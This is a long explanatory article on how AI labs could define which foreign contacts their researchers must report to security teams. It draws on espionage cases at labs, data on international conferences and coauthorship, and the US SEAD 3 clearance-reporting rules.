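# Defining Reportable Contacts for AI Researchers Who Collaborate Internationally

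## What is a reportable contact, and why would an AI lab need to define one?

Contact reporting is a security practice in which an employer requires staff to tell a security team about certain dealings with people outside the organisation. A reportable contact is any interaction or relationship that staff must report. The practice developed to protect government secrets. In the United States, people who hold a security clearance (official permission to see classified information) must report certain foreign contacts to keep it. Employers require these reports because spies and competitors often get at secrets through people, and the person they try to befriend, pay or frighten may be the only one on the employer's side who knows about the attempt.

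Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, now face a similar threat with a very different workforce. Their researchers write papers with people in other countries, talk to strangers at conferences and keep in touch with university friends on several continents. Some of their employers' funding is foreign too. The definition of a reportable contact has to be narrower than "every foreign contact", which would cover much of an ordinary working week, and more specific than "anything suspicious", which would leave each employee to decide what counts as suspicious.

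### From a gym to the security team

An engineer in Google's AI division told the New York Times about one such report, according to IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026). Earlier in 2026, a woman approached him at a gym in New York. She said her home town was a little place in California, not far from his own, and afterwards invited him to lunch close to the hotel where he was staying. He said something "felt off", and he reported her to Google's security team. He later learned that she was most likely a spy.

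Any security team would have to investigate a reported contact before answering the employee. The team records how the contact began, what the stranger wanted to know and what the employee told her. It checks whether her name and story are true, and searches its files for colleagues who have met her. It also considers what the employee works on, because a lunch invitation matters more when the employee has access to an unreleased model.

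The team then decides how to respond. The mildest outcome is a note in the file. The team may also warn the engineer's colleagues, advise him to break off the contact, or refer the matter to the FBI, which investigates espionage in the United States. If he has already revealed something he shouldn't have, the team will want to know what. He is a witness, and he isn't accusing anyone, including the woman, by reporting the contact.

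A duty to report contacts with foreigners would not have applied in the gym case, because the woman presented herself as an American from nearby and, as far as the engineer knew, she was one. He acted on a feeling, and a less wary colleague might have gone to lunch with her and told nobody. Still, this is a single case, and one that the security team took to be real. If an engineer had reported a friendly stranger who turned out to be harmless, the newspaper would probably not have covered it, so we can't tell from this case how often such feelings are right.

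### Three uses for a report

Employers collect reports for at least three purposes, and each fits a different definition.

One purpose is to spot an approach, meaning an attempt by or for an intelligence service or competitor to recruit an employee or get secrets from one. The signs are in the other person's behaviour, such as an invented background, an unusual interest in unpublished work, or an invitation that makes little sense. Nationality is a weak guide, as the gym case shows. Speed matters a great deal, because a report is much more useful if it arrives before the lunch.

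Another purpose is to identify relationships that someone could use to pressure an employee. A government could pressure a researcher in San Francisco through his mother if she lives within reach of its police, whatever her own views and even if she has done nothing wrong. Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks raised this danger in an April 2026 letter to nine AI companies, which appears in full in *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). They cite a 2025 report that found people with family or financial ties to mainland China particularly susceptible to intimidation and pressure from its government. According to Constantin's *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026), Anthropic's filing with the US securities regulator warns investors that state-backed actors and competitors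 could pressure staff after they join. A definition for this purpose depends on how close and lasting a relationship is, and on who has power over the people in it. Employees would declare such ties once and update the declaration when something changes. This is the most intrusive kind of reporting, and it places the greatest burden on staff who have moved from abroad.

The remaining purpose is to keep a record for later inquiries. After a leak, investigators want to know who met whom, and when. Two reports that looked harmless separately may also turn out to concern the same stranger. A more complete record is more useful, so this purpose favours a broad definition, under which employees report names and dates with little judgement about whether they matter, though most never will. The record can also protect employees, since someone who has already declared a friendship has less to explain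 if investigators ask about it later.

The three definitions cover different contacts. If an engineer has a sister in a country whose government pressures the families of emigrants, the sister is clearly a possible source of leverage, but she is not a sign of an approach. A stranger on a flight who keeps steering the conversation towards the engineer's unreleased work may be making an approach, even without leverage over anyone. An uneventful dinner with a visiting professor belongs, at most, in a very broad record. An employer who writes a single rule for all three purposes tends to write the broadest one, and the people looking for approaches then have to search for them among routine contacts.

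### Know-how that fits into a conversation

AI labs have two kinds of secret that matter here, and they leak in different ways. The first is model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever copies them has the model. Grassley and Banks compare taking the weights to stealing a finished product rather than a blueprint. But the weights of a large model are very large files on guarded computers, so a lab can limit who opens them, require a second person's approval and watch the network for unusual transfers.

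Algorithmic insights, the unpublished techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems, are harder to contain because people can pass them on by talking. RAND, a US research organisation, has devoted a study to them. An insight may be that one of several competing training methods works at large scale, or that an idea many researchers are publishing on has failed in the lab's unpublished experiments. Either can be explained in one sentence and could save a competitor months of expensive experiments.

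The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026), drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that Anthropic requires several employees to authorise access to core datasets, and that Google has used a system called Facade since 2018 to analyse employee activity and document access for suspicious behaviour. Such controls work on files, but no access log will show that an engineer explained a training trick over lunch. Only the people at the table know about that conversation, and the lab can only hope that its own engineer will report it.

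A researcher may not notice elicitation, which is the use of seemingly ordinary conversation to draw out sensitive information. One classic method is to make a confident claim that is slightly wrong and wait for the expert to correct it. Researchers are easy targets because much of their work is correcting and explaining. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that an approach rarely begins with a request for company secrets. It may start at a conference, through a business introduction, over drinks or on a dating app (Ma, 2026, *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*). O'Neill was talking about executives, but researchers can be approached in the same ways. A rule that covers only attempts to obtain confidential information will therefore miss some of them, because employees must recognise an attempt before they can report it, and a good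 elicitor tries to prevent that.

Documents deserve attention as well as conversations, because the clearest proven theft from an AI company was of documents. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The Justice Department said he had stolen more than 2,000 pages of confidential information about the company's AI infrastructure, IANS reports. Controls on files address a case like that more directly than contact reports do. Contacts matter at an earlier stage, when someone gives a researcher a reason to steal. In their letter the senators describe state-sponsored Chinese programmes that offer researchers abroad salaries, research funds or lab space in return for sending their knowledge to China. Such an offer may look much like any other job offer to the person who receives it.

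### What the labs do in late 2026

The labs have started hiring counterintelligence staff to detect and counter espionage. According to figures Ma cites from the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence functions in 2026 by mid-November, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI had hired 22, up from nine in 2025. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000, and one security consultant told Reuters that demand for people with relevant experience exceeds supply. It is therefore expensive to have these staff spend time on pointless reports.

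Constantin, summarising a Financial Times investigation, lists other measures:

- OpenAI has hired from the CIA, installed turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices, and placed public and private meeting rooms in separate areas.
- Anthropic has brought in former US intelligence personnel to keep watch on its own employees, in jobs that it files under "internal risk". It told the newspaper that it vets staff strictly, controls access and monitors for insider threats.
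- Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees cannot enter.

Staff also get training and advice. OpenAI's security briefings draw on old Russian attempts to recruit American diplomats through sexual entrapment, according to The Korea Daily. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all issued advice in 2026, which IANS describes as ranging from avoiding strangers at industry events to not drinking alone in hotel bars. Researchers who avoided all strangers at a conference would lose much of the benefit of attending. Advice about whom to avoid is also of little use to someone who has already talked to a stranger and is unsure whether to report it.

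The case that drew most attention to the labs' own staff came on 9 October 2026, when the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national who had worked there since July 2025. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) relays the Justice Department's account that OpenAI personnel had found a recording device around 30 September, hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Prosecutors say camera footage placed the engineer near the room on several dates and that he had no authority to enter it.

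He has pleaded not guilty to a single count of intercepting oral communications. At the start of December, prosecutors had not charged him with espionage or with acting for a foreign government. A judge granted him bail of $1 million on 24 November, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The next day, prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release, and a hearing was due on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. Prosecutors say they are still investigating what he intended to do with hundreds of audio files on his computer.

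A contact does figure in the case, but only in the argument over whether the engineer might flee. Prosecutors allege that throughout 2025 and 2026 he was in frequent touch over WhatsApp with a member of the Saudi royal family, who was recruiting him for a job on a forthcoming AI initiative in Saudi Arabia, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026). If this is true, a rule aimed purely at attempts to get secrets might miss it, since employers everywhere court AI engineers and it is not unusual for a Saudi citizen to hear from home about a job. A rule about leverage would probably cover it, because the tie lasted and the other party belonged to a ruling family. A rule requiring a broad record of contacts would have given OpenAI a name and some dates, provided that the engineer reported honestly. Every contact rule depends on honest reporting, so it helps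 a loyal employee whom someone is trying to influence but does much less about one who has already decided to keep quiet. In this case, the device itself alerted OpenAI.

On 29 April, before the arrest, Senators Grassley and Banks wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. They asked nine questions, including how each company vets and monitors people with privileged access, how many people can reach the weights, how many Chinese nationals it employs, and whether it would notify the government of a theft. None of the questions was about what employees must report about the people they meet. Counting Chinese nationals gives at best a rough measure of one kind of leverage, and it would not have helped with the woman at the gym.

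The senators wanted answers by 26 May, according to the text on Banks' site, but Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) gave the date as 20 May. Neither Banks' page nor the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley, Banks Press American AI Companies on Chinese Espionage Safeguards* includes a reply, and none of the nine companies appears to have published one.

The press accounts of the labs' security measures also don't describe a written rule on which contacts staff must report. Some labs may well have one in an internal handbook. Google's security team evidently accepts such reports and acts on them, but the engineer said a feeling prompted him to make his.

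## How much foreign contact does ordinary AI research involve?

A definition of reportable contact has to separate a few worrying contacts from a researcher's many harmless ones, so it helps to know how many are harmless. Nobody seems to have counted them for individual researchers. A rough estimate from conference records, coauthorship data and studies of where researchers come from is about 60 foreign contacts a year for someone who publishes and travels, excluding colleagues at the same lab.

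### Two very large conferences

AI researchers present much of their published work at conferences. Two of the most important are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), each December, and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), each July. NeurIPS grew from 3,852 attendees in 2015 to about 26,000 registrants in 2025, according to a NeurIPS fact sheet (2025). ICML drew more than 8,000 people to Vancouver in 2025. A year later in Seoul, it had over 20,000 on site when it opened, and general registration had sold out for the first time, according to ICML (2026).

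| Conference | Place | Attendance | Papers submitted | Papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2025 | Vancouver | more than 8,000 | 12,107 | 3,260 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | San Diego and Mexico City | about 26,000 | 21,575 | 5,290 |
| ICML 2026 | Seoul | 20,456 in person and 2,333 online at the opening | 24,661 | 6,552 |

The next NeurIPS runs from 6 to 12 December 2026 in Sydney, with satellite events in Atlanta and Paris that end a day later (NeurIPS, 2026). An American researcher who chooses Atlanta will probably meet fewer foreigners than one who flies to Sydney.

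Neither fact sheet breaks attendance down by country, but where authors work gives some idea of whom a researcher meets. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* lists 12,046 authors at institutions in China, 9,058 in the United States, 1,120 in South Korea and 1,044 in the United Kingdom, followed by Germany, Singapore, Canada and Australia. American institutions account for 35% of the authors in those eight countries, though people with several papers are probably counted several times. The Economist found a similar split when it traced the careers of almost 4,000 authors from 600 randomly chosen papers at the same conference. About 32% worked for American organisations and 37% for Chinese ones. Roughly two in three authors therefore work outside the United States.

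In 2025 China overtook the United States in papers presented at NeurIPS, and Tsinghua University in Beijing replaced Google as the largest contributor, according to an analysis in The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026).

These figures describe authors, and the share of foreigners among conference attendees may differ from the share among authors. Some authors cannot get a visa or pay for the flight, and many people attend without presenting anything.

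The amount of foreign contact also depends on what "foreign" means. If it means where someone works, about two-thirds of NeurIPS authors are foreign to an American lab. If it means where they started out, the share is much higher. The Economist found that only 12% of the 2025 authors took their first degree in the United States. A researcher chatting beside a poster can usually learn where the other person works from a name badge. To learn the person's citizenship, the researcher would have to ask, which is awkward with a stranger, or guess from a name or accent, which no employer should want.

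Foreign companies also recruit openly at these events. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, had a recruiting booth at NeurIPS 2025, where its recruiters spoke English and Chinese, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. A researcher who stops at such a booth has publicly discussed a job with a foreign competitor's representative.

### Coauthors abroad

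Coauthorship is better documented than conversation. About 48% of AI papers from the United States had a coauthor in another country, according to *Voices of Innovation*, a 2023 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET also examined 217 leading researchers at US institutions, selected by combining the top 100 by number of AI papers, the top 100 by citations and the top 100 by h-index (a measure that combines the two). Between 2010 and 2021, 82 of the 217 wrote at least one paper with someone in China. China was their most frequent foreign partner, whatever their own background.

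Among the 217, those born or educated abroad worked with foreign coauthors on an average of at least 50% of their papers, compared with under 38% for the others. Of those born or educated abroad, 40% collaborated most often with people from their probable country of origin. A rule that makes every foreign coauthor reportable would therefore require more reports from a researcher who grew up in Shanghai than from one who grew up in Ohio, even if both behave the same way.

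The coauthorship data are an unreliable guide to frontier labs, though. They stop in 2021, and about 74% of the 217 worked mainly at universities, where people publish most of what they do. The Economist notes that leading American talent has increasingly moved into secretive labs. A researcher who works only on an unreleased model may publish nothing in a given year and so have no coauthors, while a colleague who works on the lab's safety or academic partnerships may have a dozen. The 48% is best read as the rate for AI research in general. Lab researchers probably fall below it on average and vary widely.

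### Where US-based researchers come from

Of the 217 leading researchers CSET studied, at least 152 (70%) were born or educated outside the United States. The largest groups came from China (50 people), India (14), the United Kingdom (10) and Taiwan (9). CSET used CVs, LinkedIn profiles and other public sources, and left doubtful cases out of the foreign group, so the true share may be a little higher. But the foreign group also includes any American who went abroad for a doctorate.

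Most of the 217 were late in their careers or retired by 2022. For younger researchers there is a separate series of studies, which MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute, began and The Economist continued after MacroPolo closed. It samples authors at NeurIPS and uses the country of their first degree as a stand-in for origin. Among authors at US institutions:

- In 2019, 31% had an American first degree and 27% a Chinese one, according to Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*
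- In 2022, 37% had an American first degree and 38% a Chinese one, according to VnExpress' *How Chinese graduates fuel US dominance in AI*, which reports MacroPolo's data.
- In 2025, The Economist put both at roughly 35%.

So for at least six years, about two-thirds of these researchers have had a first degree from another country. The country of a first degree is an imperfect stand-in for origin. Brookings' *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership* gives the example of a member of the core team behind Sora, OpenAI's video generator, who grew up in China and finished high school in Nanjing. He then studied at Berkeley, so a count by first degree would class him as American.

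Some of the figures in circulation are wrong. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a 2026 article on how labs should screen foreign staff, gives CSET's 70% figure correctly but dates it to July 2023. The study came out in 2023 but covers papers from 2010 to 2021 and careers as of September 2022. The article also credits MacroPolo with finding that 38% of researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading conferences had a first degree from China, and that 72% of China-educated AI researchers now work at US institutions.

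Neither matches the original. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) used papers from NeurIPS 2022, not 2024, and found that 47% of all authors had started out in China. MacroPolo's 38% figure covers only authors at US institutions.

The 72% is less reliable than the misdated 38%. Both appear on an unsigned web page called *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, which presents itself as version 3.0 of the study. The site hosting the page earlier carried a notice from MacroPolo that it had ceased operations and would publish no new work there. According to the page, only 11% of top China-educated researchers still work in China. The Economist found that 58% of the NeurIPS authors with Chinese first degrees had stayed in China in 2022, and 68% in 2025. That leaves at most about a third who could now be working in the United States, so the 72% should be dropped.

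Most Chinese-trained researchers have not moved to America, so a Chinese-born engineer in San Francisco probably has most of their university friends in China, many of them in the same field. An ordinary message to an old classmate is therefore often a foreign contact with a fellow AI researcher.

American-born engineers have such friends too. International students earned 44% of US doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in 2017, according to Congressional Research Service figures cited by CSET. Most stay after graduating, but the ones who leave can become important. Sheehan and Zhuang followed up 100 researchers of Chinese origin who were at US institutions in 2019 and found that six years later 87 were still there and ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote widely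 cited papers with some of the best-known people in the field, and returned to China in 2023 to found Moonshot AI, now one of the leading Chinese labs. Anyone who shared an office with him as a student has an old friend who runs a competitor, and a security team would now look at the same friendship differently.

### A delegation from Beijing

Labs also arrange foreign contact themselves. In October 2026 a delegation from Concordia AI, an AI safety group based in Beijing, visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and briefed technical staff and other employees on China's approach to AI safety. Maxwell (2026) relays Politico's account of the trip in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI*. The group also met technology companies in New York and Washington, appeared at an invitation-only AI conference in Berkeley and took part in events around the United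 Nations General Assembly. Google DeepMind has joined discussions that Concordia hosted.

The talks covered Chinese AI research, safety concerns and whether countries could coordinate to slow the development of more powerful systems. Kwan Yee Ng, who leads Concordia's international work, said the American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States did, and how seriously Chinese companies took the risks. They had good reason to ask about the other side's intentions, because two countries can hardly agree to slow down together if their researchers never discuss it.

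A rule requiring staff to report every conversation with someone from China would have applied to any employee who spoke to the visitors. The security team would have learned almost nothing from those reports, since OpenAI was the host and presumably had the guests' names in advance. Nothing in Maxwell's account suggests that the visitors were after secrets. The team would learn something new if an engineer reported that a guest at such a briefing had later written privately to ask about an unreleased model, since the lab would not otherwise know about that message.

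### An estimate of 60 contacts a year

The estimate below is for a hypothetical researcher at a US frontier lab who publishes, goes to both big conferences and has studied with people from other countries. It counts each person once a year, however often the two talk. A contact is foreign if the other person lives or works abroad or represents a foreign organisation.

| Kind of contact | Assumed number a year | Basis |
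|---|---|---|
| Foreign coauthors | 4 | Partly data: the rate of international coauthorship and the number of authors per paper |
| Conference conversations | 40 | Data for the foreign share, a guess for the number of conversations |
| Former classmates and friends | 10 | Guess |
| Visitors, recruiters, investors and others | 6 | Guess |
| Total | 60 | |

The figure of four foreign coauthors a year has the most support. The Economist's sample averages between six and seven authors per paper, so each author has five or six coauthors. If CSET's 48% figure holds, someone who writes two papers a year will have about one with a partner abroad. To reach four foreign coauthors, they would have to write a paper largely with a foreign group or publish more than two papers that year. Four is therefore plausible for someone who publishes often but too high for many people at a lab.

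The estimate of 40 foreign conference conversations assumes that the researcher has a proper conversation with 30 new people at each of two conferences, and that two-thirds of those 60 people work outside the United States, as two-thirds of NeurIPS authors do. The figure of 30 is an assumption, not based on data. Someone who spends an afternoon presenting a popular poster could talk to that many people in a day, while a shy person might not in a week. If "foreign" meant everyone without an American first degree, about 53 of the 60 conversations would be foreign.

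The ten classmates and friends are a guess, and the number surely varies widely with a person's history. An engineer who moved from Beijing or Bangalore at 22 may be in touch with far more than ten people back home, while one who has always lived in California may have two or three foreign contacts of this kind. The six others are also a guess, since the Concordia visit and the ByteDance booth show that such contacts happen but not how often. Foreign investors hold stakes in some labs, though most researchers probably never meet one.

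The total of 60 contacts could easily be half or twice as large, but its make-up is more informative. Forty are conference conversations, mostly with people the researcher will not see again, so the same person would have 20 contacts in a year without travel. The number of reports will therefore depend far more on how a rule treats brief meetings with strangers than on how it treats coauthors or friends. A lab can't ignore all such meetings, though, because the gym approach in New York also began as one.

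### Colleagues with foreign passports

The figure of 60 leaves out the people a researcher talks to most, the lab's other employees. Many of them are foreign nationals, though no lab publishes how many. The Economist examined 483 people whom OpenAI credited for its GPT-5 model, including designers, marketers and managers, and found that 15%, or about 72 people, had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. When Meta set up its superintelligence lab, half of the lab's researchers were from China, according to a leaked staff list.

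People with a degree or birthplace abroad are not necessarily foreign nationals, and many of them have become US citizens. Others will wait a long time to become citizens. CSET found that Indian applicants for one common type of employment-based green card whose cases came up in November 2022 had waited at least 11 years. The US rule for staff with security clearances counts even green card holders as foreign nationals.

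This question can quickly become practical, as it did for Anthropic in June 2026. According to Just Security, the US Commerce Department told the company on 12 June that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no way to screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

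A rule requiring researchers to report all contact with foreign nationals, with no exceptions, would produce absurd results in such a workplace. On a team of six Americans and four foreign nationals, each American would have four colleagues to report, and each foreign national would have three. That makes 36 reports about four people whom the lab hired and whose names, passports and job histories it already has on file.

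Exempting colleagues entirely would go too far. The former Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026 was an employee when he took the documents, and a colleague who keeps asking for files unrelated to his work is worth reporting whatever his nationality. A lab could exempt colleagues from any duty based on nationality and still ask staff to report such behaviour. The lab would also need to decide whether interns, contractors and visiting academics count as colleagues, because they may work alongside permanent staff for months without going through the same checks.

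## How does the US rule for cleared staff draw the line?

Security Executive Agent Directive 3 (SEAD 3) sets out which foreign contacts people with US security clearances must report, and it is the text a lab would most naturally copy. The Director of National Intelligence, whose office (ODNI) oversees the American intelligence agencies, signed it on 14 December 2016, and it took effect on 12 June 2017. The directive exempts most conference conversations, because whether a contact must be reported depends mainly on how close the relationship is. It suits a lab less well than it suits the government, since many lab employees are not American and someone who wants the lab's secrets may be American.

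### Who has to report

ODNI's *Security Executive Agent Directive 3* covers anyone who has access to classified information or holds a "sensitive position", a job whose holder could do material harm to national security even without seeing a classified file. It includes contractors, consultants and grant recipients but excludes the President, members of Congress and Supreme Court justices. A federal regulation, eCFR's *§ 117.8 Reporting requirements*, requires companies that do classified work to follow the directive.

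An engineer at a frontier lab who has no clearance therefore does not have to report anything to the government under SEAD 3, even if he has access to the weights of the lab's best model. A colleague with a clearance for a defence project does have to report, and the requirement covers her friendships and foreign holidays as well as the project.

The directive sets a minimum, and agencies may add to it. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission have five days to report a contact, according to NRC's *Required Reporting for Clearance Holders*. The directive itself only requires staff to report contacts "as soon as possible". Many websites mention a five-day limit, but Jones, in *The Exact Reporting Threshold for a Foreign Contact Under SEAD 3*, traces it to the rules on changed travel plans.

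Some reporting duties also increase with access. Everyone the directive covers must report foreign contacts, but only people at the Top Secret level or its equivalent must report a foreign bank account or a foreign roommate who stays more than 30 days. A lab could likewise require more reporting from the few people who can access the model weights than from everyone else.

### Three triggers and an exemption

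SEAD 3 leaves each agency to make its own rules for contact in the course of official duties. Under the Department of Defense's *Implementation of Security Executive Agent Directive 3* (2020), contact that happens solely as part of the job needs no report unless affection or obligation enters into it. For unofficial contact, any one of these triggers makes a report compulsory:

- any contact with a known or suspected foreign intelligence entity, which can be a government service, a private organisation or a single person
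- a continuing association with a known foreign national that involves "bonds of affection, personal obligation, or intimate contact"
- "any contact with a foreign national that involves the exchange of personal information"

A single meeting is reportable under the intelligence trigger. "Limited or casual public contact" with foreign nationals need not be reported unless another part of the directive requires it. The same rules apply whether two people know each other in person, by post or online.

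The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) supervises security at companies that do classified work for the Pentagon. A foreign national is anyone who is not a US citizen or national. According to the official answers in DCSA's *32 CFR Part 117 NISPOM Rule*, this includes a friend with a green card but not a friend who is both American and French.

According to ODNI's *Frequently Asked Questions for Employees*, cleared staff who meet many people at conferences don't need to ask their citizenship unless the contact becomes close and continuing. Staff would not normally need to report a single lunch with a friend's foreign business partners.

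Under the conference answer, staff should also tell the security office if they believe a foreign individual is trying to obtain sensitive information or asking "specific work related questions". This part is less helpful, because scientists presenting posters are routinely asked specific questions about their work. ODNI has some reason to worry about conferences, though. Its briefing on the directive, *Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3*, includes an example of how foreign intelligence services target people, in which you meet someone who shares your interests at a professional conference.

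An employee who reports a continuing association gives the person's name, citizenship and occupation, the nature of the relationship, how long it has lasted and how often the two are in touch. After that, the employee must file an update only if the contact changes significantly. Jones describes a 2024 appeal that shows what may count as such a change. A defence contractor's employee had ended a relationship with a foreign woman on an FBI agent's recommendation, then flew across the country to resume it. The appeal board found this "inarguably" significant. It also held that his reports to a previous employer did not fulfil his duty to tell the new one.

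The directive would probably require few reports from the researcher with about 60 foreign contacts a year. The 40 conference conversations are casual, and contact with coauthors who are only coauthors is part of the job. Most of the reports would be about the ten classmates and friends, because an old friendship with a foreign citizen is a continuing association that involves affection. The researcher would report each of these friends once, and most of the friendships would need no update for years.

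### The older test on the clearance form

Before SEAD 3, people declared foreign contacts mainly on Standard Form 86 (SF-86), the questionnaire they completed when applying for a clearance and again at each reinvestigation. As quoted by ClearanceJobs, the form covers "close and/or continuing contact" within the past seven years with a foreign national to whom the applicant is "bound by affection, influence, common interests, and/or obligation". It also counts the ties of the applicant's spouse or live-in partner, while SEAD 3 counts only the employee's own.

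The form is much broader in one respect, because it includes "influence" and "common interests," which do not appear in the directive. Jones suggests that even a shared hobby could count as a common interest. Researchers share interests with many of their contacts. Two people who have written to each other for a year about the same machine learning problem have continuing contact and a common interest, even if they have no particular feelings for each other. An applicant who read the form literally would list such a person, while an employee could leave the same person out under the directive's relationship trigger.

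The directive is also broader in that an exchange of personal information can make a contact reportable without any bond. It requires reports much sooner, too. Before the State Department adopted the new rules in January 2022, staff could wait until their next SF-86 to report close contacts from most countries, according to The Foreign Service Journal's *New Contact Reporting Requirements* (2022). Reinvestigations are years apart, so a security office could learn of a friendship long after it had mattered.

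The government is replacing the SF-86 with a new form, the Personnel Vetting Questionnaire. ExecutiveGov reports that contractor staff whom the government vets continuously must submit an updated form every five years. They must also file SEAD 3 reports in between, so both tests still apply.

### Do business cards and friend requests count?

The directive does not define "personal information". In a ClearanceJobs article, Sean Bigley, a lawyer who then represented clearance holders, listed some awkward cases: paying a foreign shop by credit card, swapping business cards abroad, and chatting about families with other guests on a cruise. Bigley did not dismiss the concern, since a few such details can be enough to find someone's home address or the names of their relatives. But he doubted that anyone could report every such contact, and he worried that the few important reports might be overlooked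 among so many.

Some agencies interpreted the wording literally. The Defense Logistics Agency, for example, told its staff to report any contact that resulted in an exchange of personal information, including online contact.

DCSA gave contractors a narrower reading in August 2021, more than four years after the directive took effect. Under its guidance, an exchange of personal information is reportable only if all of these conditions hold:

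- The employee knows the foreign national's name and nationality.
- The employee has shared something that the public could not reasonably be expected to find, and that the employee would not willingly make public.
- The contact recurs, or the employee expects it to.

DCSA also excludes details that any customer would give a shop, work information that an employee passes on for the employer, and whatever people exchange "on the basis of being personable, not personal". The last distinction is sensible, and most people would know roughly what it means for small talk on a cruise. It's harder to apply when the same passengers have talked for a few evenings and start discussing private matters, such as a divorce.

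Under this guidance, an ordinary business card doesn't count. A researcher's name, employer and work email are usually printed on their papers. In a later article for ClearanceJobs, Bigley asked about a card with a direct line that its owner would not want on the internet. The exclusion for work information probably covers that card too, if the owner hands it over on the employer's business.

The rule is less clear about adding someone on social media. ODNI's answer mostly repeats the triggers and adds that each agency will provide further guidance. A connection on a professional networking site reveals little that isn't already public, but an employee who posts photographs of their children on a private account is sharing them with a limited group. If one of that group is a foreign national whose nationality the employee knows, the first two conditions hold. The third depends on whether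 merely seeing each other's photographs counts as recurring contact, which DCSA leaves open. Some intelligence agencies avoid the problem by requiring staff to report even passive connections with foreign nationals. Bigley calls this "arguably overkill but at least a clear requirement".

DCSA also makes its answer less clear by defining personal information, elsewhere on the same page, as any data that can identify an individual, including a name. It adds that details of family, friends, employment or finances may count. By that definition, people exchange personal information whenever they introduce themselves. The two answers can be reconciled if the broad one defines the term and the three conditions decide what to report, but an employee who read only the broad one would report far too much. Jones notes that the State Department doesn't require a report when people only exchanged personal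 information, so the same facts can be reportable in one part of the government and not in another.

Unclear rules are themselves a security risk. A critic in The Foreign Service Journal (2007) argued that hostile intelligence services exploited ambiguities in the State Department's older contact rules to entrap and pressure diplomats. Such pressure presumably works best on someone who is unsure whether an innocent contact broke the rules. A researcher who failed to report a friendship because the wording was vague could be vulnerable in the same way.

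### A professor, a poster and a year of emails

DCSA has turned its guidance into a yes/no exercise for employees, which Exum and McEllen reproduce in their training slides, *SEAD-3 Reporting Requirements & Standard Practice Procedures*. Suppose that a researcher with a clearance presents a poster at a conference. A French professor stops to ask about it, and for the next year the two exchange emails about research methods. The researcher knows the professor is a French citizen and has no reason to think she works for anyone but her university.

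| Question, in short | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Do you know or suspect a link to a foreign intelligence entity? | No | Continue |
| 2. Is this a marriage or legal partnership? | No | Continue |
| 3. Do you live together as more than roommates? | No | Continue |
| 4. Are you adopting a child who is not a US citizen? | No | Continue |
| 5. Is the person a US citizen or US national? | No | Continue |
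| 6. Is it a continuing relationship with affection, intimacy or personal obligation? | Continuing, but with none of these | Continue |
| 7. Do you know the person's name and nationality, have you shared private information, and will the contact recur? | Yes, no and yes, so not all three | Continue |
| 8. Have you shared a home for more than 30 days? | No | No report |

For most of these questions, an employee who cannot answer should talk to the company's security officer. But on question 5, an employee who doesn't know the other person's citizenship goes on to the next question.

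A year of purely scientific emails therefore needs no report, which seems right. But small changes to the story have odd effects. If the researcher mentions in month eight that his marriage is failing, and expects to keep writing, the answer to question 7 becomes yes and he must report the professor. If she has become a friend by then, he must report her under question 6. Neither change has an obvious date, so two honest people in his position might report months apart, or one might not report at all.

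Now suppose his marriage is fine, but the professor asks which training method his employer chose for an unreleased model. None of the eight answers changes unless the question makes him suspect that an intelligence service is involved. The exercise does not count professional interaction as personal information, and a question about an unpublished training method is professional. An AI lab would care far more about this email than about the one on his marriage.

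The exercise is only part of what cleared staff must follow. SEAD 3 separately requires them to report attempted elicitation, blackmail or coercion, whoever is behind it, and the contractor regulation has its own paragraph on suspicious contacts. A lab that copied only the foreign-contact paragraph and the exercise, the parts that look most like a definition, would omit those duties.

### What goes wrong if a lab copies the text

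Clearances normally go to US citizens, so SEAD 3 can treat everyone else as foreign. This causes problems in a lab, where many close colleagues are not US citizens. DCSA softens the rule for foreign colleagues, so a working relationship alone does not usually make them reportable. The exemption ends once affection or personal obligation develops, or once the relationship moves outside work and the two share private information. Under this rule, an American engineer who goes climbing every weekend with a colleague on a green card, and knows all about her family, would have to report her to their employer.

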